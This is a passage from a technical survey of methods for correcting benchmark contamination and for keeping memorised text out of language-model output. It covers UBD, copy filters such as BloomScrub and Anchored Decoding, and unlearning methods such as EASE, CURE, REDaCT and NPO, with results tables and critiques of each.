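| UBD update, T = 0.5 | 52.0% | 33.1% | 0.52 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0, the output correction brought accuracy on the leaked half almost exactly to the reference level. The update removed about half of the inflation. Raising the threshold to 0.5 weakened the correction because MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so the right answer can be the most probable option even when its probability is well below 50%.

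As in the earlier MATH-MCQA example, paraphrasing and shuffling the options improved the total, cutting RC from 17.2 points to 8.4, but moved the individual answers further from the reference. Both forms of UBD moved them closer. Sun, Zhan and Gales describe the improvement for Llama as over 40% on both per-question measures, but the reductions in their figures are between 28% and 38%. KL divergence fell by more elsewhere, by 53–55% for Qwen on MMLU-Pro, 64–68% for Llama on MATH-MCQA and 50–53% for Qwen on MATH-MCQA.

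Some of this improvement may not come from identifying memorised questions. Contaminated models are overconfident, so almost any method that spreads out their probabilities could bring them closer to the reference. One such method is to average the five contaminated copies. The KL divergence from the reference to this average is at most the mean of the copies' separate divergences, and it is smaller if the copies disagree. Sun, Zhan and Gales do not report a result for the plain average, so it is unclear how much the estimated factor adds. They also do not report how far a single uncontaminated copy lies from the five-model average used as the reference, so it is hard to judge how close 0.52 is to the best achievable result.

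### Damage to unleaked questions

UBD lowered accuracy on unleaked data, although Sun, Zhan and Gales describe it as "preserving model performance on uncontaminated data". On the unleaked half of MMLU-Pro, Llama's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 30.0% with the output correction and to 33.3% with the update, both at a threshold of 0. Across the two models and two benchmarks, the correction lowered accuracy by between 12 and 19 points and the update by between 7 and 9.

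These losses are overcorrections, because the contaminated model's score on the unleaked half was already about right. The halves were split at random and each model trained on a different one, so the contaminated model's 42.2% on the unleaked half is comparable to the reference model's 43.4% on the leaked half.

The description is based on the size of the changes to the model's output distributions. Measured against the contaminated model before repair, the correction had a mean KL divergence of only 0.09 on the unleaked half, and the update 0.17. But small changes can alter many answers if they all go in the same direction. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.50 and its closest rival 0.45. A standard deviation of 0.05 produces a factor of 0.9, which lowers the right answer's probability to 0.45 and raises the rival's to 0.495. The model then gets the question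 wrong, even though the KL divergence is only about 0.005.

The output correction can only push scores down because α̂ is never greater than 1. It can lower the probability of the right answer but never raise it, and the wrong options can only gain, so it can turn a right answer wrong but not the reverse. On a hard question that never leaked, small accidents of training might lead two copies to give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and two to give it 0.2. The factor is then 0.6, and a lucky copy at 0.6 falls to 0.36, but the unlucky copies at 0.2 do not rise to compensate.

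For the correction at a threshold of 0, the mean probability difference on the unleaked half was 0.106. Since every change is downward, the probability of the right answer fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, close to the 12.2-point drop in accuracy.

The update may not match its targets exactly, but the targets have the same downward bias. The update also trains the model on every question in the benchmark, including the unleaked half. This leaves no unseen benchmark questions, so results on the unleaked half do not show how the update would affect questions outside its training set.

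An evaluator who does not know which questions leaked will report a single score for the whole benchmark. The following table shows that score, which is the average of the scores on the two halves, at a threshold of 0. The expected score combines the reference model's accuracy on the leaked half with the contaminated model's accuracy on the unleaked half.

| | Expected | Untreated | UBD correction | UBD update |
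|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 42.8% | 51.4% | 36.9% | 42.7% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 45.4% | 57.7% | 42.3% | 47.8% |
| Llama, MATH-MCQA | 55.0% | 66.0% | 46.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, MATH-MCQA | 65.6% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 67.0% |

The correction that closely matched the reference on Llama's leaked half gives a total 6 points too low. The update comes within 2.4 points of the expected score in all four cases, but only because its errors cancel. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the updated score is still 8.7 points too high on the leaked half and 8.9 points too low on the unleaked half.

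This balance depends on half of the benchmark having leaked. If UBD had the same effect on leaked and unleaked questions at other leak rates, a 10% leak would inflate Llama's MMLU-Pro score by 1.7 points. The update would then leave the score 7 points too low, and the correction would leave it 11 points too low. On the same assumption, the update makes the total score more accurate only if more than about 26% of the questions leaked, and the correction does so only if more than about 41% did. A low score after UBD is therefore not evidence of contamination, since a clean model would probably lose points too.

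Other methods produce the same kind of cancellation. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) re-examined LNE-Blocking, which the same two lead researchers had introduced a year earlier. They contaminated Llama 2 7B with half of the GSM8K test questions and estimated the probability of solving each question from 50 sampled answers. LNE-Blocking did best of the four methods tested on the usual comparison of average scores, coming within 2.4 points of the clean model. But it left an average of 10.4 points of inflation on some questions and removed 8.4 points too many on others.

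Hou and colleagues also found that averaging the error over questions can favour a useless repair. If the clean model fails most questions, a repair that makes the model fail every question will match it most of the time. On GSM8K, this repair had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.24 for shortcut-neuron patching and 0.38 for no repair. They therefore group the questions by the clean model's chance of solving them and give each group equal weight, which puts the useless repair last with an error of 0.49. The problem is probably less serious for the UBD results, because the reference models answered between 43% and 66% of the questions correctly.

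### Requirements and alternatives

UBD's output correction works only on questions with a fixed list of options and a known right answer. Sun, Zhan and Gales suggest that it could be extended to free text by correcting each token in turn, but they have not tested this.

RailCap, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, handles written answers and needs only one model and no answer key. It first records the model's greedy answer. While sampling a new answer, it checks whether the last four tokens match any four consecutive tokens of the greedy one. If they do, it lowers the logit of the token that came next in the greedy answer to the second-highest logit. The sample can still follow the memorised answer, but has a good chance of departing from it at every step. On the GSM8K test, RailCap reduced the grouped per-question error from 0.326 to 0.191, and it had the lowest error in all six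 combinations of model and contamination type. Hou and colleagues did not compare it with UBD.

RailCap relies on samples from one contaminated model being too similar to each other, while UBD relies on different copies being too dissimilar. These opposite signs are compatible because one copy may produce a memorised answer almost every time while another copy, trained in a different order, does not.

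The need for copies is the main practical obstacle. An outside evaluator usually cannot make them, because each copy has to train on the same contaminated data. The developer would have to release them, and Sun, Zhan and Gales point out that LoRA makes this easier, since each copy adds only a small set of weights. However, a developer who can train five copies could instead search the fine-tuning data for benchmark questions and train one model without them, which would take fewer resources and produce an actual clean model. UBD is more useful if the leak consists of paraphrases or translations that such a search would miss.

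The experiments also cover only leaks during fine-tuning. If a benchmark leaked during pretraining (the long initial training on general text), every LoRA copy would start from the same memorised answers. The copies would probably agree on them, so UBD would leave them almost unchanged. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models that share more of their training disagree less, and they identify this as a limitation of LoRA copies in particular.

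Separately pretrained copies would avoid the problem, but they are rare and mostly small. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides nine new seeds for each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement on ordinary text falls by 17% to 37% with each tenfold increase in model size. UBD's fixed multiplier of 2 does not account for this decline.

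The effect of a pretraining leak can also change before anyone tests the model. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), much of the effect of benchmark questions inserted early in pretraining faded as training continued, although questions repeated 144 times still had a measurable effect at the end. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that further pretraining on fresh data almost closed the gap between contaminated and clean models, but that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inflated scores again, by up to 4 points. The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on the size of the leak. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, fine-tuning on a benchmark's official training questions did not change the loss on test questions that had appeared 10 times in pretraining, but raised it when they had appeared more often. An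 evaluator who fine-tunes a released model to create copies may therefore strengthen or weaken the contamination.

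## Keeping memorised text out of generated output

A corrected test score can be useful even if some answers are wrong. A public chatbot has to meet a stricter standard, because one long copied passage or one real telephone number may cause harm. Corrections for multiple-choice tests, such as UBD, do not apply to a chatbot's free-text answers.

Telling the model not to copy achieves little. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, gave a model the first 200 tokens of news articles and compared its continuations with the real ones. When they added an instruction about copyright, the longest match stayed at 542 characters in one set of articles and grew from 314 to 575 in another. Developers therefore filter or rewrite the output, combine the model with another one, or adjust its logits.

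### Blocklists

MemFree uses a blocklist of text that the model must not reproduce. Before each token is added to the output, MemFree checks whether it would complete an n-gram on the list. If it would, the model has to generate a different token.

Suppose the list contains the sentence "The dog barked at the moon" and the filter blocks runs of four words. Once the model has written "The dog barked", it cannot add "at". It can still write "The dog barked towards the moon" or "A hound howled at the moon", because neither shares a run of four words with the original. The filter stops exact copying but not paraphrase. Ippolito and colleagues, who introduced MemFree, warned in their paper's title that preventing verbatim output "gives a false sense of privacy".

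MemFree also never revises text the model has already written, so the words "The dog barked" stay in the output. After one substitution, the model may return to the original wording. A larger n leaves longer memorised fragments in the output, while a smaller n blocks ordinary phrases and names.

R-CAD (reversed context-aware decoding) works without exact matches by running the model twice at each step, once with a blocklisted passage in the prompt and once without. A token that becomes more likely when the passage is present is probably part of that passage, so R-CAD lowers its score. Running the model twice halves the generation speed. R-CAD also offers little protection if the search that selects the passage picks the wrong one.

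BloomScrub, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose, lets the model finish its answer before checking it:

1. Store every run of 25 characters from the protected texts in a Bloom filter, a compact record that can be searched quickly.
2. Look up every run of 25 characters in the answer, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. Join overlapping matches into longer quotes, so that 26 matches in a row make a quote of 50 characters.
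3. If any quote reaches a chosen length, ask a language model to reword the answer, and give it the list of quotes to remove.
4. Check the new version and repeat, up to a maximum number of rounds.
5. If a long quote still remains, refuse to answer.

A Bloom filter sometimes reports a false match, but it never misses a real one. Only if the system also uses the optional refusal in step 5 does this guarantee that no quote longer than the chosen length from the stored texts reaches the user.

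The certificate covers only verbatim copying. Zhang, Yu and colleagues accept paraphrase because United States copyright law generally protects an author's wording but not the facts. The method is therefore poorly suited to protecting personal details. A telephone number has fewer than 25 characters, so the filter would not detect it on its own.

The next table gives their results on two sets of news articles. The accuracy columns show the word overlap (F1) between the model's answers to factual questions about the articles and the correct answers.

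| | Longest match, NewsSpan | Longest match, NewsQA | Accuracy, NewsSpan | Accuracy, NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8% | 27.7% |

BloomScrub left the shortest matches and barely affected factual accuracy. R-CAD did better on typical NewsQA outputs, winning 65.3% of comparisons on a range of similarity measures, against 52.7% for BloomScrub. But R-CAD still let through some long copies, and the relevance of its answers fell from 3.5 to 2.7 on a five-point scale.

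Blocklists need upkeep and miss paraphrases. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) tries to avoid both problems by working on the model's internal signals. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses these signals as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. SCOPE finds the features that respond more strongly to copyrighted text than to general text, and sets them to zero whenever they become strongly active. On news and book passages, it won 68.5–71.7% of comparisons, while R-CAD won 63.3–66.9% and MemFree won 49.0–64.5%. These figures are averages over typical outputs, so we can infer little from them about the longest copy that might get through.

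### Combining two models

CP-Fuse, a method by Abad and colleagues, combines two models whose training sets share no protected text. A continuation to which both models assign high probability is probably ordinary language, whereas one that is likely under only one model may come from a passage that model has memorised. At each step, CP-Fuse chooses the distribution that minimises the larger of its KL divergences from the two models.

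Suppose "moon" and "fence" are the only possible next words. A model that has memorised the sentence gives "moon" a probability of 95%, and the other model gives it 5%. CP-Fuse gives it 50%. A few dozen such steps make an exact copy of a long passage extremely unlikely.

Separating the training data is hard. Famous text appears in many places, like the song lyrics that Jha and colleagues traced to at least 147 documents. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) also points out that developers often do not disclose what existing models were trained on.

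TokenSwap pairs a large model with a small one, because small models tend to memorise less. For a fixed list of common words, such as "the" and "of", it replaces the large model's probabilities with the small model's, and it leaves all other probabilities unchanged. A memorised passage usually contains many of these words, so the change can interrupt it at many points. He et al. object that small models also memorise famous text, that each language needs its own list, and that a copied stretch may contain none of the listed words.

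### Anchored Decoding

In February 2026 He and colleagues proposed a method with an adjustable limit on copying. Anchored Decoding combines a "risky" model, trained on a mixture that may include protected text, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it looks for the distribution p that is closest to the risky model while staying within a budget kₜ of the safe one:

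minimise KL(p ‖ p_risky), subject to KL(p ‖ p_safe) ≤ kₜ.

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities,

p ∝ p_safe^w × p_risky^(1 − w),

where w is the smallest weight between 0 and 1 that meets the budget. In the example with two words, let the risky model give "moon" 95% and the safe model 5%. A budget of 0.1 allows "moon" 17%, and a budget of 0.83 allows it 50%. With a budget of 2.65 or more, the risky model's 95% passes through unchanged.

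Most tokens need little of the budget because the models roughly agree, so the method saves what is left for later. It also starts with a debt if the prompt itself looks memorised. For the token at position t, counting from zero,

kₜ = max(0, (t + 1)k − Sₜ − δ).

Here k is the allowance per token, Sₜ is the divergence used so far, and δ is the debt. For each token of the prompt, the program takes the logarithm of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's. It then sets negative values to zero and averages the five largest to get δ. If k is 1 and the debt is 6, the first six tokens come from the safe model alone. He and colleagues added the debt because they found that most copying begins early in a continuation.

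**The guarantee.** The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. For texts of up to T tokens, the method therefore guarantees that

KL(p(text | prompt) ‖ p_safe(text | prompt)) ≤ K, where K = kT.

This protection depends heavily on the total budget, K. Suppose the safe model gives each token in a 200-token passage a probability of 5%. A budget of 20 then limits the chance of reproducing the whole passage to about 3%, a budget of 200 limits it to about a third, and a budget of 600 sets no limit at all. He and colleagues tested budgets from 20 to 4,000, so at the higher settings any reduction in copying was observed in experiments but isn't guaranteed. They also derived a version that bounds the worst case instead of the average. Its output was more fluent but less factually accurate.

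The guarantee is relative to the safe model, so it depends on that model's training data being free of protected text. Openly licensed blog posts and forums may quote famous lines from protected books, which the safe model can memorise. He et al. say that the guarantee is not a legal certificate. It also does not cover protected text that a user pastes into the prompt.

The two models must normally share a vocabulary, so He and colleagues trained TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters, to use the same vocabulary as Llama 3.1. They also built a version of the method that works on bytes instead of tokens and can combine models with different vocabularies.

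**Copying and quality.** The main test asked models to continue excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. He and colleagues averaged six measures of overlap and scaled the result so that 0% is the risky model's level of copying and 100% is the safe model's. The table gives the best quality each method achieved with Llama 3.1 70B while scoring at least 75% on this scale. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches support. Fluency is a language model's rating of the book continuations, from 1 to 5.

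| Factuality / fluency | Safe model: TinyComma 1.8B | Safe model: Comma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.16 / 4.1 |
| MemFree | 0.37 / 3.18 | did not reach 75% |
| R-CAD | 0.37 / 3.38 | 0.46 / 3.46 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 / 3.21 | 0.23 / 3.75 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.49 / 3.90 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 / 4.02 | 0.52 / 4.23 |

Anchored Decoding also had the best scores with the four other pairs of models, though its lead over TokenSwap was sometimes small, such as 0.52 to 0.49 for factuality with Comma 7B. The test setup put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. CP-Fuse is designed for two equally capable models, but one model in each pair was far weaker. MemFree and R-CAD had a blocklist of only one retrieved passage per prompt, which imitates realistic use but makes them vulnerable to search errors.

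A safe model much smaller than the risky one adds little overhead. With TinyComma, generation was about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone, compared with 1.3 times for CP-Fuse and TokenSwap. However, a small safe model has learned fewer facts. A large divergence may mean that the risky model is reproducing a novel, or that it is producing a rare fact the safe model never learned, and Anchored Decoding suppresses the output in both cases.

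### Subtracting the forget set's contribution

The corrections above aim to prevent copying, not to imitate a model retrained without the forget set. If p is the deployed model's probability for an answer and p_retain is the retrained model's, then

log p_retain = log p − Δ, where Δ = log p − log p_retain.

Subtracting Δ from the deployed model's scores would give exactly the retrained model's scores. Since the retrained model does not exist, Δ has to be estimated.

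ULD estimates it with a small assistant model that has the opposite of the usual goal. The assistant learns the forget set thoroughly and learns to give every token equal probability on the retain set. Its logits are then subtracted from those of the deployed model:

corrected logits = deployed logits − α × assistant logits.

If the assistant model gives every token the same logit, subtracting its logits leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The subtraction lowers memorised tokens the most when the assistant model gives them higher logits, as it does on text it has learned from the forget set.

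The difficulty is that forgotten and retained material often resemble each other. An assistant that has learned the biography of one novelist may also favour answers that are right for another. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, address this in EASE, a method from November 2026 that uses two assistants:

corrected logits = deployed logits − β₁ × deletion logits + β₂ × compensation logits.

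The deletion assistant learns the forget set along with similar retained examples, and the compensation assistant learns only the similar retained examples. Adding the second assistant's logits should restore what the first removed by mistake. An invented example with both weights at 0.8 shows the effect:

| Candidate token | Deployed logit | Deletion logit | Compensation logit | Before | Subtraction only | Both |
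|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the forget set | 6 | 4 | 0 | 71% | 33% | 9% |
| Supported by the retain set | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26% | 27% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 40% | 11% |

Subtraction alone makes the unrelated token the most likely one. With compensation, the answer that the retained data supports comes out on top.

To train the assistants, Cong and colleagues first measure how similar each retained question is to its closest match in the forget set. The most similar questions form the "near" group and the rest the "far" group. Each assistant starts as a copy of the deployed model's lower layers with LoRA weights added, and training changes only those weights. The training objective combines the ordinary loss on the examples the assistant should learn with a penalty, weighted five times as heavily, for any departure from a uniform distribution on the rest.

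| | Learns | Stays uniform on |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion assistant | Forget set and near group | Far group |
| Compensation assistant | Near group | Forget set and far group |

Cong and colleagues removed 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU's invented authors from two models. The aggregate score combines forgetting and utility.

| | Llama 2 7B: 1% | 5% | 10% | Llama 3.1 8B: 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
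| Retrained model | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| ULD | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Best rival to EASE | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| EASE | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

EASE had the best aggregate score in five of the six settings. Closeness to the retrained model matters more than a high score, and EASE stayed within 0.03 of that model's score in every setting, while ULD fell short of it by as much as 0.10.

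The aggregate figure does not show that answers about the remaining authors also got worse. When Llama 2 was made to forget 5% of the authors, the overlap between its answers about the others and the correct answers fell from 98% to 79%. With ULD it fell only to 93%, and the retrained model stayed at 98%.

Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 questions that each ask about one forgotten author and one retained author. They scored each response by its ROUGE overlap with the forgotten facts, which was 0.315 for ULD and 0.245 for EASE, and therefore report that EASE leaks 22.2% less. However, the retrained model scored 0.282, almost halfway between the two. If the goal is to match that model, EASE removed slightly too much and ULD slightly too little, and neither was clearly better.

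One of these questions asked which prize an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had won and for which book. The correct answer is the Prix Goncourt for *Promise by the Seine*. EASE produced a "Mediterranean Fiction Prize" and a book called *Veiled Lovers in Algiers*, neither of which appears in his biography. The retrained model's output included only "several French-language literary awards". For a real person, a confident false statement could do more harm than the original fact.

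**Results on MUSE.** The figures for ULD and EASE are averages over three training runs.

| | News: verbatim | Knowledge | Utility | Books: verbatim | Knowledge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| ULD | 4.0 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 52.1 |
| EASE | 12.1 | 34.2 | 53.1 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 55.2 |

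On the news articles, EASE came much closer to the retrained model than ULD did on all three measures. Privacy leakage, which should be zero, was 33 for EASE and 75 for ULD. On the books, EASE removed far too much knowledge, scoring 6.8 when a model never trained on them scores 30.3. Cong and colleagues count lower scores as better here, so removing too much knowledge improves a method's ranking.

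EASE is also sensitive to its settings. Lowering the weights for both assistants from 1.3, the value used for the main news results, to 0.8 raised the knowledge score from 32.3 to 40.7. The choice of the near group matters even more. In one TOFU setting, picking the group's 40 examples at random instead of by similarity lowered the aggregate from 0.59 to 0.34. Searching for the 40 closest examples among 500 candidates instead of 200 lowered it from 0.56 to 0.22, even though the larger search found closer matches. EASE needs only a ninth of the retained examples that most rival methods use on TOFU, but supplying more may worsen the result.

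### Correctors that check a draft

A filter on the question can miss an indirect request. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models that were meant to forget that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author in TOFU, is a civil engineer. When asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", without her name, models protected by two earlier methods still gave his profession.

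The method they propose, CURE, checks the answer instead:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A keyword search uses the question and the draft to find the most relevant entries in a database of forbidden facts.
3. A corrector, which is a set of LoRA weights attached to the same model, judges whether the draft reveals any of these facts.
4. If it does, the corrector rewrites the draft. Otherwise the user receives the draft unchanged.

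Kim and colleagues train the corrector in two stages. In the first, the corrector is given each draft once with facts that the draft reveals and once with facts that the draft does not reveal, and learns to tell the two cases apart. It also learns to imitate rewrites by GPT-4o. The second stage trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original draft, because imitation alone can leave it too likely to produce the original.

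On indirect questions, CURE reduced leakage by 69.2%, compared with 6.7% for RMU, which changes the weights, and 11.2% for ECO, which detects sensitive questions and perturbs the prompt. With CURE, a developer can handle a new request by adding a fact to the database, without further training. CURE still leaks a substantial amount for a system meant to stop disclosure.

Reasoning models pose a further problem because they write out intermediate steps, so a model may state the forbidden fact in its reasoning and then decline to answer. Changing the weights to prevent this can destroy the reasoning. Maccoby and Wang (2026) found in *REDaCT* that one such method, R²MU, produced repetitive or unfinished reasoning on at least 95% of questions about the forget set.

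REDaCT, published in October 2026, corrects the reasoning at the point where the leak begins. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning, together with the question and up to two preceding sentences. When it finds a leak, the system deletes that sentence and everything after it. The system then inserts a corrective embedding, a learned list of numbers that takes the place of a token, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the classifier finds no leaks or the system reaches a maximum number of attempts. The same classifier also checks the final answer.

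Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Crimson Horizon*, and its reasoning begins "Let me think about this." REDaCT removes the next sentence because it names the author. The embedding then leads the model to end its reasoning and say it does not have enough information. Maccoby and Wang train the embedding to make such refusals likely and the leaking continuation unlikely. Another loss term stops the embedding from making unrelated reasoning from the retain set more likely than the refusal.

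Maccoby and Wang report that REDaCT removed all leaks from the answers and nearly all from the reasoning on a version of TOFU with written reasoning. It refused every question about the forget set coherently, without inventing facts. Always refusing suits a ban on disclosure, but it differs from the behaviour of a model retrained without the forget set, which would sometimes guess or answer from related knowledge. The classifier learns from labelled examples of the forget set, so new deletion requests would probably require more training, which CURE avoids.

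### What remains in the weights

Like all output corrections, these methods leave the content in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the blocklist, the safe model or the assistants. Keeping the weights private does not fully solve this, because an employee or thief may still get access to them.

Some corrections create new copies of the material they are meant to keep out of the output. CURE stores its forbidden facts in a readable database, and EASE trains its deletion assistant to reproduce the forget set. A developer who uses either method to protect personal details has to guard the database or assistant as carefully as the model.

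## Retraining a model toward soft targets

To remove content from the weights, a developer has to train the model further. The earliest methods only lower the probability of the memorised text. Later methods also specify where that probability should go by training the model towards a soft target.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It raises the loss on the forget set, which means minimising

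L = average of ln P(y | x) over the forget set,

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the memorised text y after the prompt x. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) applied this to language models and reported little or no damage to general ability in the larger ones. Later tests were much less favourable, such as the MUSE results above, where gradient ascent destroyed all of the model's utility.

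The damage comes from the size of each update. A training step lowers the memorised token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The downward push is 0.10 when the memorised token's probability is 0.90, and 0.99 once it has fallen to 0.01. The method therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped predicting, and it has no stopping point. In ordinary training, the same factor shrinks toward zero as the model learns the token.

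Nobody chooses where the freed probability goes. If the other three options have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the first gets the largest upward push, so its lead over the other two grows with every step, even if it is not a sensible answer. Because all predictions share the same weights, these growing changes also affect unrelated text.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove information about two invented authors from a model trained on TOFU. Forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. A developer could stop at the peak, but its timing varied between tasks without a clear pattern. Adding ordinary training on the retain set does not always prevent collapse. When Hu and colleagues asked a model trained with both methods for an invented author's birth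 date, it repeated one Cyrillic token about 60 times.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a training method that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the memorised text as the rejected answer and has no preferred one. Its loss is

L = (2/β) × average of ln[1 + (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β],

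where P₀ is the model's probability before the repair and β is a setting. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight,

W = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β).

At the start of training, P equals P₀, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. If β is 0.1, the memorised answer has 20 tokens and the probability of each token halves, W falls to 0.4. If each probability instead falls to a tenth, W is about 0.02 and training on that answer almost stops. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

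For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. In their tests on TOFU, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method that reached a forget quality above 0.05 when removing 20 of the 200 authors while preserving most of the model's utility.

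The retain set improved forgetting as well as utility. Forget quality rose as the retain set's weight in the loss increased from 0 to 2, then fell as the weight increased to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retained examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact. The retrained model also answers in the usual form with the wrong fact, so this makes the unlearned model's answers more like the retrained model's.

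NPO slows the fall in the memorised text's probability but sets no level at which it should stop, because its loss is lowest when that probability is zero. It also measures progress from each item's starting probability. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that NPO therefore pushes weakly memorised items far lower than necessary, while strongly memorised ones may not fall far enough.

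They propose SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average log-probability per token. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives its loss as

L = −(2/β) × average of ln σ(−β × a − γ),

where a is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, γ is a margin and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With β = 1 and γ = 0, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95, and one at 0.1 gets 0.18. NPO would start both at 1. SimNPO therefore puts more effort into the items that need it, but its loss is also lowest at a probability of zero.

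### Three targets for the same distribution

Training toward a soft target has an endpoint because, with the cross-entropy loss described earlier, the gradient on each logit shrinks to zero as the model approaches the target.

UNDIAL, Unilogit and SHRED each build the target from the model's own output, a technique called self-distillation. The model that supplies the target is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. The methods differ in what they do to the memorised token:

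- UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount, γ, from its logit.
- Unilogit sets its probability to 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- SHRED removes it completely at selected positions and leaves the other positions unchanged.

All three then scale up the probabilities of the remaining options in proportion. The table shows all three applied to one distribution, with its four options treated as the whole vocabulary.

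| | Memorised token | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Unilogit | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| SHRED, selected position | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In practice, Unilogit and SHRED have nearly the same target at a single position. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so Unilogit's target for the memorised token would be about 0.00003. Unilogit looks closer to UNDIAL here only because the vocabulary is so small.

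Which target is best depends on what a retrained model would predict. Suppose the retrained model keeps the other three options in the same proportions. The distance between it and each target is then just the gap in the memorised token's probability:

| Retrained model's probability for the memorised token | No repair | UNDIAL | Unilogit | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
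| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The first row might describe a common phrase or a fact that many retained documents repeat, which needs almost no repair. The last might describe a rare surname that appeared only in the forget set. The contaminated model gives the token a probability of 0.90 in every row, so we cannot identify which row applies from its output or from a target calculated from that output alone. A retrained model might also rank the other tokens differently, and none of these targets would reproduce that ranking.

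Cong and colleagues point out that a target of this kind is exact only if the retrained model agrees with it. They also prove a minimum error. If the retrained model gives a set of answers a total probability of ρ and the repair limits that total to α or less, where α is below ρ, the repaired distribution is wrong by at least ρ − α. Completely suppressing an answer to which the retrained model gives a probability of 0.40 therefore causes an error of at least 0.40, however well the method handles the other options.

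UBD, the method based on disagreement between copies, addresses this by estimating a separate reduction for each question. RKLD, a method from 2024, instead uses a strengthened teacher, which is a copy of the model trained further on the forget set. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) describes RKLD's target logit as the original logit minus α times any increase in the strengthened copy. If the extra training raises a name's logit by 1.5 and α is 2, the reduction is 3, as in the UNDIAL example. A common word whose logit hardly changes keeps nearly its original value. The strengthened copy shows which tokens the forget set supports, but not how much support those tokens would have had without the forget set.

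### UNDIAL: a fixed target

Dong, Lin and colleagues (*UNDIAL*, 2024) calculate the target once from the original model and reduce the logit of every token in the forget set. They tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, using passages those models are known to have memorised. Overlap in the next table is the share of three-token runs in the model's continuations that match the original text. Text quality is the MAUVE score, which is higher when generated text is more like human text. Strength is on a different scale for each method.

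| GPT-Neo 125M | Strength | Overlap | Text quality | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL | 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.010 |
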